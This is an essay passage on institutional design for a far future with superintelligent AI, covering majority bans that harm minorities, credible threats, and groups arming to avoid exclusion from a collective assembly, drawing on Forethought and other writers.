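Forethought's worry about majority bans has a present-day parallel in most rich countries, which have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs. For someone who thinks pleasure is the only good, these drugs may be among the best things money can buy. A similar ban in the far future might prevent most of what such a person would consider valuable, with hardly anyone in the majority noticing a loss.

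Suppose a practice provides nine tenths of what 5 percent of people value and mildly disgusts everyone else. If A claims that the practice is dangerous, the other 95 percent have little reason to check the claim, because they would lose nothing from a ban. Shue's condition that precautions must not sacrifice too much would not protect the minority if the majority counted only its own sacrifices.

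The minority might buy permission, since it cares far more than the majority does. But then the majority could profit by banning harmless things and charging people to do them, much like the meat-eater in Ord's warning about moral trade.

Yudkowsky's original rules would have helped the minority by giving extra weight to strong wishes, but hurt it by requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In an assembly, people would have to report the strength of their own wishes, so both sides would have a reason to exaggerate.

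The assembly could require anyone proposing a ban to identify an unwilling victim. This would allow a ban on torture but not on drugs that adults take willingly. Dangerous experiments that had not yet hurt anyone would need a separate rule, with a standard of evidence like the one for other catastrophe claims. The ban on torture should also apply to punishments. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* warns that people who agree on some moral goals might cooperate to punish wrongdoers excessively, so even a law against cruelty could be used to justify cruel punishments.

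### Threats

None of these rules stops a group from threatening the others to get more. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. Alice can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources.

Such a threat works only if Bob believes Alice would carry it out, even though she would gain nothing by doing so once he had refused. Forethought hopes that superintelligent AI will make contracts unbreakable, which would help groups trade, but the same technology could make threats believable. If Alice binds herself to punish a refusal and Bob has already bound himself to refuse, the animals will suffer although neither of them wanted that.

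Executed threats could destroy much of the future's value even if they were rare. If the same resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, threats that used 1 percent of all resources would cancel the good done with the other 99 percent. The damage would be small on some views, such as one where the future's goodness has a ceiling, good and bad count together in one total, and bad things don't weigh especially heavily. But if good and bad count separately, and only the good has a limit, Forethought expects the future to be worse than nothing.

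Even threats that nobody carries out can do harm. People with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to groups with fewer scruples. Cooperation might make this worse, because a group united around shared values is easier to threaten with something all its members hate. Forethought thinks such groups would still gain overall by cooperating, but people who care mainly about preventing suffering might not.

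### Paying groups to become dangerous

In the bidding contest between A and B, unsupported claims could be enough to change the result of a worst-case rule. A rule that requires evidence can still have the same weakness as Steel's test, because groups can create the evidence by making their own exclusion catastrophic.

Suppose each of ten groups values its share at 10 and can spend 1 on weapons that would deter the assembly from excluding it. If every unarmed group expects its rivals to have it excluded, even a harmless group gains 9 by arming itself. If all ten do so, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of using its weapons by mistake, the assembly's caution will have created almost a 10 percent chance of at least one disaster.

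The assembly could instead announce, before anyone arms, that it will ignore any harm a group would deliberately cause in response to the assembly's decision. It would still consider what everyone would lose without B, such as knowledge that only B's people have. This policy would discourage new threats. But if B has already built the weapons and can no longer back down, refusing B may lead to the catastrophe, while giving in would encourage the next group to do the same.

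B might also disguise a threat as a prediction by saying that it can't restrain its radicals, so the assembly should ask whether B could prevent the harm and is choosing not to. A might describe B's ordinary defences as a threat, but weapons that B would use only against an invader don't make the world worse for anyone who leaves B alone.

Guaranteeing everyone a share from the start removes one reason for threats, because B no longer has to force its way in. B could still threaten others to get a larger share. It might also change its own members so that they sincerely wanted what the others feared most. In a parliament like the one Cederborg criticises, this would increase B's bargaining power without any threats. His rule against counting hostile preferences would remove that advantage, and so would basing the bargain on the values people held before anyone had a reason to change them.

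Forethought thinks it is worth trying hard to prevent threats that destroy value, even if doing so requires sacrifices. But it is not confident that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that the system would last. A group that expects to gain from making threats has little reason to agree to such a system.
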